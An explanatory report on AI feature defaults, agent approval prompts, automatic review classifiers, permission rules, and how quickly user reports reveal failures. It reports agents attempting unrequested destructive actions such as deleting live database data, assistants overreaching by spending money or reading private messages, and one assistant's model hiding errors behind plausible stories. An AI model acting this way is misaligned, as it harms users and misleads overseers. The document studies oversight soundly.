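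The artificial workspace probably made people seem less careful than they are. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing bad could happen in a test. Someone working on a company's live database has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The study does not show which effect was stronger.

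Automatic review would still stop more dangerous commands than a typical user even if real users were much more careful than people in the experiment, but heavier use might offset that advantage. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and review let through 116. If people ran so many more tasks in auto mode that agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, more would get through than before. If real users refused 60% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, the break-even point would fall from 7.8 times as many attempts to about 3.6. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes. This increase is well below either threshold, but those users had chosen auto mode, and code changes are an imperfect measure of how many risky actions an agent attempts.

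Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to such use, which may not represent all users. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Unrequested harm graded 7 or above, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

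Auto mode was still optional, so differences in who used it and for which tasks could explain part of the gap. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, harmful sessions would have been more common in auto mode overall, despite the lower percentage. To rule this out, readers would need the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode.

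Anthropic also commissioned adversarial tests from outside firms, in which auto mode generally did well but did not stop every attack.

Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the review is useful. Like a count of users' rejections, this figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. At the 0.4% error rate from March, if one action in a thousand were dangerous, 100,000 actions would produce about 89 correct blocks and 400 mistaken ones. Users who see mostly mistaken blocks have a reason to override them, including the correct ones.

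Both of Anthropic's accounts still recommend that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The evidence supports automatic review over the habits of an average user, but it provides little basis for comparison with an expert who reads each command before it affects something important.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules seem like a solution, since people could decide once, before they tire, what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. No company or university sponsored the study.

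Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had assigned. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused each action. A second had automatic review. Unlike in Claude Code, the model could only allow an action or refer it to the user, and it referred all seven overreach actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

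| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjustment for differences between actions. The gap with automatic review was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group completed nearly all the necessary actions. Standing rules took less time than individual approval, even including the time spent setting the rules (last column), but the difference was not statistically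 significant.

The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The clearest example is the rule for private information. Setting it to "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants didn't know in advance which requests would come.

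It is less clear why they then approved more than the other groups did. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That would raise the approval rate among prompts, but it can't explain why more overreach went through in the whole group, which includes everyone's "never" rules. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show whether this happened, though participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. People also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take but had covered with an "ask" rule.

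The group sizes also reflect a change in recruitment. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. These later recruits do not explain the result, because the gaps were slightly larger in the initial random sample, at 25 and 19 points, though that sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

People who approved each action stopped 60% of the overreach in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Several differences could explain the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so anyone reading the prompts soon learned that the assistant often went too far. Anthropic planted one dangerous command among many safe ones. Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas Anthropic's were trying to finish some coding. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, with the amount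 or recipient, and the day ended after 18 prompts, before most people would tire.

The two studies also measured different things, since approving a dangerous command is a mistake for almost anyone, while overreach can be welcome. Of the 34 people who approved actions one at a time, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and most presumably noticed that they hadn't asked for it and didn't mind. Yan's 60% therefore understates how often people noticed overreach, and it would be a poor estimate of how often they would catch a rare disaster. Anthropic's design is closer to real conditions for an agent that mostly behaves well, while Yan's better fits an assistant that often spends money or sends messages without being asked.

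Yan's automatic review group also shows that giving people the final decision can weaken a model's check. The model flagged every overreach action, but people approved 46% of them.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, when approval prompts were still the default, found that people moved towards this approach as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

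Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a reduction in supervision. Users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, but once they stop approving, they need to watch. That is plausible, so a fall in manual approvals does not by itself prove a fall in oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more skeptical, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

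It is hard to tell from the rise in interruptions whether experienced users are more vigilant. They may give the agent longer tasks, and a longer turn offers more chances to interrupt, so the rate per action could have stayed the same or fallen. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

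Users also can't interrupt some actions in time. A user who sees the agent heading towards a poor design has minutes to stop it, but a command that deletes a database can finish before they have read it. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible, so watching may be adequate for most work, but irreversible actions need a check before they run.

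The agent's own questions are another check. In the same research, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The new default therefore replaces one reviewer of dangerous commands with another and also removes some occasions on which a user would have discovered that the agent had misunderstood the task. The planted-command experiment didn't measure that loss.

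### Different defaults for different actions

A single default for a whole session applies the same rule to renaming a file and deleting a customer database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk ones go ahead, risky ones need approval and some never run. Claude Code partly supports this in auto mode, where an "ask" rule still prompts the user and a "deny" rule blocks the action, as it does in every mode. An administrator could let the agent edit code freely, require a person's approval before it releases a new version to customers, and block it from accessing the payroll system.

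Such limits are more reliable as rules, which stay in the settings, than as instructions in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning that it should not upload code, the classifier will block uploads. But it rereads the conversation each time to find that instruction, so the block can lapse if the instruction is lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

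Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the remaining ones also have to be easier to judge, because the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in existing products show a raw command on a single line. A better prompt for the branch deletion would list the branches and show that colleagues share them and whether anyone could restore them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and asking for extra confirmation when it is not. It is still unclear whether such previews improve decisions or only make people more confident in them.

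When people can reverse an action, the developer can rely less on someone noticing a mistake in time. Saved checkpoints, for example, let a user restore earlier versions of files. Yan suggests a short countdown before an action, during which the user can cancel it. This treats silence as consent, as in the update Alders described, so it suits moving an email to another folder much better than sending one.

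## Calculating how soon failures come to light

A developer often learns that an AI feature is making mistakes only when people complain. How long that takes depends on how many failures occur each day, what share of them people report, and how many reports the developer needs before acting. Estimates of these three numbers are enough to calculate the average wait and the number of failures that happen before a correction.

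### A simple model

Suppose that N people have a feature on, each uses it u times a day, and each use has a probability p of failing. The number of failures per day is

f = N × u × p.

People report a share r of these failures, which is the reporting rate defined earlier, so the developer receives f × r reports on an average day. If the developer acts after k reports, the expected wait is

k / (f × r) days.

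Failures continue at f per day throughout the wait. Multiplying f by the length of the wait gives k/r, because f cancels out. Failures also continue for the L days the developer takes to respond, so the expected total is

k/r + f × L.

If ten times as many people have the feature on, the wait before a problem comes to light is a tenth as long, but the same number of failures occur during it. Ten times as many failures then occur during the response.

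The table applies this to a feature offered to 100 million people, each of whom would use it once a day if it were on. One use in a million fails, and the developer acts after five reports and takes three days to respond. Under default-off, 2% of people have the feature on and report 5% of failures. Under default-on, 90% have it on and report 1%, because most of them never asked for it and check it less. The figures are invented, but the evidence on defaults described earlier makes both adoption rates plausible.

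| | Default-off | Default-on |
|---|---|---|
| People with the feature on | 2 million | 90 million |
| Failures per day (f) | 2 | 90 |
| Reports per day (f × r) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average wait for five reports | 50 days | 5.6 days |
| Failures during the wait (k/r) | 100 | 500 |
| Failures during the response (f × L) | 6 | 270 |
| Failures in all | 106 | 770 |

When the feature is on by default, the problem is found nine times sooner, but about seven times as many failures occur. A company that catches a fault within a week may therefore have done more harm than one that took two months.

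The risk to each user, however, is higher under default-off. Someone with the feature on uses the faulty version for 53 days at a risk of one in a million per day, or 53 in a million overall, compared with about 9 in a million under default-on. The total across all users is still higher under default-on because 45 times as many people face the risk.

Chance also affects how long detection takes. If failures and reports occur independently, the fifth report would take 80 days or more to arrive in about one in ten default-off launches, and about nine days or more in the same share of default-on launches.

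Responding quickly prevents more failures when a feature is on by default, because more people are exposed. Cutting the response time from three days to one would prevent 180 failures under default-on and only 4 under default-off. Acting after three reports instead of five would prevent 200 under default-on and 40 under default-off. But a developer can't simply act on every report, because some are wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found in Microsoft's records that 6.6% of the generative-AI incidents reported by people were false alarms.

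### When default-on does less harm

Much of the gap comes from the assumption that people report a fifth as many failures when the feature is on by default. In the email example, average vigilance fell from 30% to 11.7%. If people reported the same share of the errors they noticed, that drop would cut a reporting rate of 5% to about 2%. The next table shows how the results change with the reporting rate.

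| Reporting rate (off / on) | Wait, default-off | Wait, default-on | Failures, default-off | Failures, default-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 1% | 50 days | 5.6 days | 106 | 770 |
| 5% / 2% | 50 days | 2.8 days | 106 | 520 |
| 5% / 5% | 50 days | 1.1 days | 106 | 370 |
| 1% / 1% | 250 days | 5.6 days | 506 | 770 |

If users report the same share of failures under both settings, default-on causes 264 more failures, whatever that share is. The extra failures all occur during the three-day response, so the totals would be the same if the developer could stop the feature instantly. For default-on to cause fewer failures, its users would have to report a larger share of failures, which could happen if the people who opt in are those who trust AI most. If those people reported 1% of failures and the wider public reported 2.2%, default-on would cause 497 failures and default-off 506.

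Default-on can also do less harm when failures get worse with time, because the feature spends fewer days in its faulty state. Suppose criminals discover a way to misuse it, and the damage from each new failure doubles every week. For a launch with an average wait, the total harm equals about 3,800 first-day failures under default-off and 1,200 under default-on, even at reporting rates of 5% and 1% respectively. If the damage takes longer than about ten days to double, default-off does less harm. The comparison also assumes that the damage grows equally fast under both defaults, but criminals may work harder on a feature with 90 million users.

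Other failures keep doing harm until someone repairs them, as when an assistant files a bill in the wrong folder and late fees mount up. The relevant measure here is the total number of days that misfiled bills spend in the wrong folder. Again assuming an average wait, and a correction that repairs every earlier mistake, the total is about 2,800 days under default-off and 3,300 under default-on. If default-on users reported 1.2% of failures instead of 1%, their total would be lower than that of default-off users. For this kind of harm, the choice of default therefore depends on the reporting rate, which few developers know to within a fraction of a percentage point.

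### How many failures people report

Drug side effects offer a comparison because researchers have measured how often they are reported. Regulators rely on doctors and patients to report side effects. To test how well this works, researchers monitor patients closely and count how many of the side effects they find reach the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

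These figures imply a reporting rate of about 6%, with a typical range of 2% to 18%. At 6%, a developer who waits for five reports should expect 83 failures first, compared with 28 at 18% and 250 at 2%. The 5% in the worked example is close to the rate at which drug regulators receive reports, while the 1% is below the typical range.

People do not reliably report serious harm either. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported. Such differences make it risky to borrow a reporting rate from another setting. *Patterns of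 Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown.

Reporting rates for AI are likely to be lower in many cases, because a patient with a rash at least knows that something is wrong, while a user may not notice an AI's mistake. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to look for signs of failure in 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

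So at most about a fifth of these failures drew any visible reaction, and reporting would be rarer still, because a user who types "that's wrong" to the chatbot hasn't told its developer. The 79% figure is high partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw the new answers, so the test can't show how people would have reacted.

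Fewer failures are good for users, but they mean a fault takes longer to discover. If the feature in the worked example failed one-tenth as often and reporting rates stayed the same, the average wait for the fifth report would rise from 50 to 500 days under default-off and from 5.6 to 56 days under default-on. The number of failures before that report would not change.

Even people who notice a bad answer may not report it. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), chatbot users described restarting the conversation or trying another company's chatbot. Some inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback. In the developer's usage data, a restarted conversation can look like increased interest.

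### Duplicate and scattered reports

The model treats each report as separate evidence of the same fault. In practice, a single incident may draw thousands of complaints, or there may be thousands of incidents with at most one complaint each. Google's AI Overviews have had both problems.

When Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, people soon posted its absurd answers on social media, such as advice to use glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a post published about two weeks after the launch, that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It had tested the feature extensively before the launch, but wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". The best argument for wide exposure is that some failures appear only when enough people type enough strange questions.

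But the errors that spread were the funny ones. According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until screenshots of the answer went viral. Google also found many faked screenshots, including some about depression and smoking in pregnancy, so its staff had to work out which failures were real before fixing them. Publicity also changes the reporting rate. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention and the newness of the drug among the things that can affect how often people report a reaction. After a news story, a developer may receive five reports in an hour even though the fault is no more common than before.

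Less striking errors can last much longer. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range for liver tests in January 2026, about 20 months after the American launch. A Guardian investigation had found some of the feature's health information misleading. The answers ignored age, sex and ethnicity, according to a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A patient who looked up the range would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The full delay is unknown because it isn't clear when the misleading answers first appeared.

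The correction was also narrow. IBTimes UK reports that slight rewordings of the same questions could still produce an overview. If each wording counts as a separate fault, each may cause few failures a day, even on a service with billions of searches. Suppose that 20 people a day see a wrong answer and one in a thousand reports it. Five reports would take 250 days on average, by which time 5,000 people would have seen the answer. Google's search volume would shorten that wait only if the company grouped related complaints.

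The number of failures also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Google found content that violated its policies, such as harmful or obscene text, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Ordinary factual errors are far more common. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the AI start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches for the New York Times. It found that 85% of overviews were correct in October and 91% the following February, after Google had switched to a newer model.

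Oumi estimates that this means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. If all 5 trillion searches a year produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but not every search produces one. The questions also came from a standard benchmark, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be higher or lower. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be millions of wrong answers an hour, far more than anyone could report one by one.

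In the article, a reader named Punwasi caught an error about the wrestler Hulk Hogan because a newspaper headline directly below the overview contradicted it. Readers can't count on seeing such a contradiction. Oumi found that about half of the overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support, so even readers who open the links may be unable to tell whether a statement is true.

### Failures that look like success

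A false but fluent answer may give the user and the software no sign of an error, so the reporting rate can be close to zero. Wider use of the feature then hardly speeds up detection, because even 90 failures a day produce no reports if nobody recognises them.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. In the failures Wu considers most dangerous, the language model received an error and turned it into a plausible story for the user. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks showed no problem during most of the incidents. A person found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. That figure covers only failures that were eventually found in one system, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

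Larger services have a milder version of the same problem. In the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, people, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of generative AI incidents and 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The data end in February 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. Most of the serious AI incidents involved slow performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output.

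Incidents reported by people took longer to resolve than those caught by monitors, partly because a monitor's alert often comes with diagnostic data and a link to repair instructions. A developer who relies on user reports should therefore allow for a longer response as well as a longer wait before the failure is reported. Across all causes, AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than other incidents, with averages of 1.12 and 0.65 in a unit of time that Microsoft did not disclose.

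Apple's news summaries show how much damage a slow response can do. They appeared next to publishers' logos as if the publishers had written them, so a reader had no obvious way to spot a false one. Most of the people who spotted errors worked in news. The BBC complained after a summary of its headlines falsely told readers that Luigi Mangione, accused of murder, had shot himself. Willison (2024) discussed that error in a blog post on 14 December, along with another in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". A Washington Post columnist later reported a false summary of his own paper's news.

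According to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the December complaint until January, when it promised to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it decided to suspend the news summaries. The decision was public by 16 January, 33 days after Willison's post, and the update that suspended the summaries for ordinary users came on 27 January, 44 days after the post. Most of the known delay therefore came after someone had noticed the problem.

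Apple's news summaries were optional at the time, which limited the damage. If the response takes 44 days, the worked example gives 188 failures with the feature off by default and 4,460 with it on by default. If Apple had left the summaries running when the January update turned its AI features on by default, a known failure would have reached many more people.

### Slow and diffuse harm

Some faults make a product slightly worse for many people without producing a specific error they could report. The developer then has to distinguish new complaints from the usual ones. Suppose a company normally receives 100 complaints a day about quality, give or take about 10. A fault that adds 10 a day is hard to see on any one day. Over nine days it adds 90, while the ordinary variation in a nine-day total is about 30, so the increase is hard to dismiss.

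If people reported half as many of the failures, adding only 5 complaints a day, reaching the same confidence would take 36 days. Halving the reporting rate therefore quadruples the wait, rather than doubling it as in the simple model. If ten times as many users were exposed to the feature, complaints of both kinds would also increase tenfold, and the original nine-day wait would fall to about one day.

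Anthropic had this difficulty twice. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users reported worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation. The reports grew more frequent until late August. Three separate bugs had caused the worse answers.

In spring 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

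| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's own tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and finding its cause took more than a week.

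The longest-lasting problem came from a change to a default. Anthropic had lowered the reasoning setting to make Claude Code faster and told users about the change. Users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and an easier control, but most people kept the lower setting, so the settings alone would have given the impression that users were content. Anthropic reversed the change because enough users complained, and it credited people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

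### Harm to people who are not users

The model assumes that whoever suffers a failure is using the feature and can report it. That was not true of the image tool Meta launched on 7 July 2026, which let people name any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures of that person. Account holders had to opt out if they objected, and Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness.

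Some people made the images and others appeared in them, and the controversial default applied to the second group. A user who got the picture they wanted would have no reason to report it, and it would count as a success in Meta's usage data. The person in the picture might strongly object but never learn that it existed, so counting user reports would miss much of the harm.

Opposition came quickly anyway. The actor Hannah Einbinder told her followers that the setting had been turned on automatically and urged them to turn it off. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave similar advice on 9 July and called "anything other than a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. A talent agency and the consumer group Public Citizen also objected. On the afternoon of 10 July, just over three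 days after the launch, Meta added a note to its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

Three days is very fast, but people were objecting to the default itself, so they didn't have to wait for a bad image to appear. The setting applied to every eligible account from the first day, and anyone who read about it could object. The episode is good evidence that an unpopular default can provoke a rapid response when well-known people and organisations oppose it, but it provides almost no evidence about how soon a rare harmful image would have been noticed.

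Public complaints may not have been the only pressure on Meta. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* cites a report that the Indian government planned to examine whether the tool complied with its laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). SAN also quotes Clara Fulks, the founder of a digital-literacy consultancy, who says Meta removed only the ability to tag an account. She says a related option that let people "remix" others' posts stayed on by default, and that Meta did not delete the images people had already made. The harm to people shown in those images therefore did not end after three days.

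## Getting feedback that represents the users

A developer can learn of failures through six main channels. The people who appeared in Meta's generated images could use only two of them, complaints and outside reports, because they weren't using the tool. Users have more channels, but each has gaps that depend on whether the feature started on or off. The table lists the main gaps for message summaries.

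| Channel | What it can reveal | Main gap under default-on | Main gap under default-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Crashes, delays, threads archived unopened | False summaries that read well | Faults on devices that few early users own |
| Ratings | Which summaries people like | People who never asked for summaries and scroll past them | People who would dislike summaries and never turned them on |
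| Complaints | Failures that annoy people or cost them something | People who don't realise that AI wrote the text | Rare faults, because there are few users to meet them |
| Reviewed conversations | Errors a reviewer can find by reading the thread | People who withhold their data | Kinds of message that early users don't receive |
| Switch-off rates | Dislike strong enough to make people act | People who can't find the setting or have forgotten it | Everyone who never had the feature on |
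| Outside reports | Errors found by journalists, researchers or third parties | Errors in private messages | Features that few outsiders have tried |

A single user switching a feature off is more informative when the feature is off by default. That user has probably tried it and changed their mind, while someone who turns off a default-on feature may never have used it.

### Who presses the buttons

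Ratings take little work to collect, but many products make them hard to give. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. Some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile app. Feedback forms that listed types of problem always included quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

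The researchers, some of whom worked at eBay, also gave 13 eBay users an imaginary problem and watched them try to report it. People readily chose the thumbs-down button for an unhelpful answer, but some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead when they considered the problem serious. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that thumbs ratings can miss some of the worst failures even when users notice them.

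*From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) also points out that satisfied and dissatisfied users press a feedback button more than neutral ones do, and that asking everyone for feedback persuades some people to give it and irritates others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers satisfy users, 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The developer receives 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, an approval rate of 47%, although 90% of the answers satisfied users.

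Errors of this size are plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple average of ratings could be 40 to 50 percentage points from the true quality. In the paper's own simulations, the average was off by 25 to 43 points, and a statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. The correction relied on assumptions about how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outweigh them, and a developer would have to get those figures from another source.

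Users' messages provide more feedback than their thumbs ratings do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant through about 36,000 turns over nine weeks, and found that signs of satisfaction or frustration in their messages were far more common than thumbs ratings. These signs are also biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was frequent in the later turns of conversations and positive feedback was rare. People who leave after one answer, as most did in Potts and Sudhof's sample, send no later message that could show their reaction. This method also requires access to users' messages, which many may not want to give.

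### Separate defaults for the feature and its data

Using a feature and sending data to the developer can have different defaults. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital-rights organisation EFF, points out that people who find AI features useful may still not want companies to train on their work, and that many AI tools collect usage data by default.

The next table uses the earlier forecast for an email service with 100 million users. It also uses invented data-sharing rates for people with summaries, 95% when sharing is on by default and 2% when it is off by default.

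| Feature | Data sharing | People with the feature | People whose data the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 94 million | 89.3 million |
| On | Off | 94 million | 1.9 million |
| Off | On | 6 million | 5.7 million |
| Off | Off | 6 million | 0.1 million |

When the feature and data sharing are both on by default, the developer gets the most complete feedback but has the weakest claim to consent, because users who do nothing get the feature and share their data without having agreed to either. The 4.7 million people who refuse to share may also be the ones with the most sensitive mail.

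When the feature is on by default and sharing is off by default, 92 million people use the feature without the developer seeing how it performs for them. The developer learns about the failures they encounter only if they complain or an outsider finds the same fault. This combination protects privacy but leaves the most users unobserved, so it needs one of the alternatives described below.

If summaries are off by default and data sharing is on, the data cover nearly everyone who has turned summaries on. These data are good for finding faults that affect current users but poor for predicting what would happen if the company turned summaries on for everybody else. If both are off by default, the data come only from people who chose to turn on both. In practice, more than 2% of people who turn on summaries might agree to share their data, because people who like a product enough to turn it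 on may also trust its developer more.

A low rate of opting out of data sharing doesn't show that users agree to it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) found that companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI don't clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies. People who refuse can also be missing from the data used to count refusals, as websites that blocked the crawler were in *Who sets the consent signal?*

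Developers can lose useful data by asking for too much at once. Some people who object to having their messages used for training would still send an error report. If one switch covers both, opting out of training also stops the error reports.

### The argument over Go's telemetry

In February 2023, the developers of Go, a programming language created at Google, held a rare public debate about a data-sharing default. Russ Cox, who led the project, opened the discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain* (2023), by proposing that Go's own tools, such as its compiler, send usage data unless the user opted out. The programs that users wrote in Go would send nothing.

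Cox's case for default-on rested partly on sampling. About 16,000 reports a week would measure any percentage to within one point at 99% confidence, however many people used Go. If all of the estimated two million installations took part, each would send a report less than once a year on average. The reports would contain weekly totals and no user or machine identifiers, and the team would publish all the data it received.

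Some participants objected on principle. One wrote that what he did on his computer was none of the Go team's business unless he chose to make it so, and that neither a good design nor legality changed that. Another trusted the current team but pointed out that its successors could collect more once the channel existed. Others distrusted Google, doubted that opt-out complied with the GDPR, or asked how the team would remove fake reports. A supporter of opt-in thought it might be worth having even with a tenth of the value. Participants also suggested compromises, such as a reminder for people who had not decided, or consent that expired on a set date.

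On the project's mailing list, in *Go and telemetry* (2023), a developer raised a problem that neither default would solve. Some people built his program for their own machines only three or four times a year, so the telemetry would probably miss them. The team might then conclude that hardly anyone depended on those kinds of machine. Data that counts uses rather than users can make a feature look unimportant when someone needs it only twice a year.

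Cox closed the discussion on 10 February, after 506 comments, and on 26 February he wrote that the plan was now some form of opt-in. Telemetry first appeared that October in gopls, the program that helps code editors understand Go. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that about 100 people enabled uploading and that almost none of the data came from Windows. The team then showed a prompt to some users of VS Code, a popular code editor. By the time the prompt had reached 5% of those using the editor's Go plug-in, about 1,800 people were taking part each week, but the sample now contained too many VS Code users.

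As Cox had warned, opt-in required constant recruitment. But even this small, skewed sample revealed many faults the team hadn't known about. The programmers had added checks to gopls for conditions they believed impossible, and had rarely seen the checks fail in tests. Telemetry showed that many of these conditions did occur. Some of the faults were invisible to users, while others caused missing cross-references or slightly wrong suggestions, which people might find annoying but not bother to report.

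In January 2025, findleyr (2025), one of the developers, wrote that telemetry had helped the team find and fix many crashes, and that a growing number of users was now producing a long tail of seemingly impossible errors. Uploading was still opt-in as of November 2026, according to Go's public telemetry page (2026).

The Go team's experience supports opt-in reporting for finding faults, because one report can prove that a fault exists. It gives less support to opt-in reporting for measuring how common a fault is. With 1,800 reports, the random error would be about 3 percentage points at the same 99% confidence, but that margin doesn't include the error from the missing Windows users.

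### How people who agree differ from the rest

*Go Developer Survey 2024 H2 Results* (Merrick, 2024) compares developers recruited through the Go blog with developers recruited through prompts shown to randomly chosen users of two code editors. Of the blog respondents, 16% wrote Go on Windows, compared with 33% and 36% in the two random groups. The blog respondents were also more experienced. A developer who relied only on them would underestimate by about half how many people a Windows fault could affect.

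Medical researchers have studied the problem for longer, because they often need patients' permission to use medical records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies, only one of which tried both procedures. That study concerned children's vaccination and hospital records in South Australia, and 21% of parents agreed under opt-in, compared with 95.6% under opt-out. In the opt-in studies, people who agreed were more likely to be male and had more education and higher incomes. However, the average consent rate in those studies was 84%, so opt-in does not have to mean a small sample. The procedures differed widely, and a nurse asking patients in person will get more answers than a letter.

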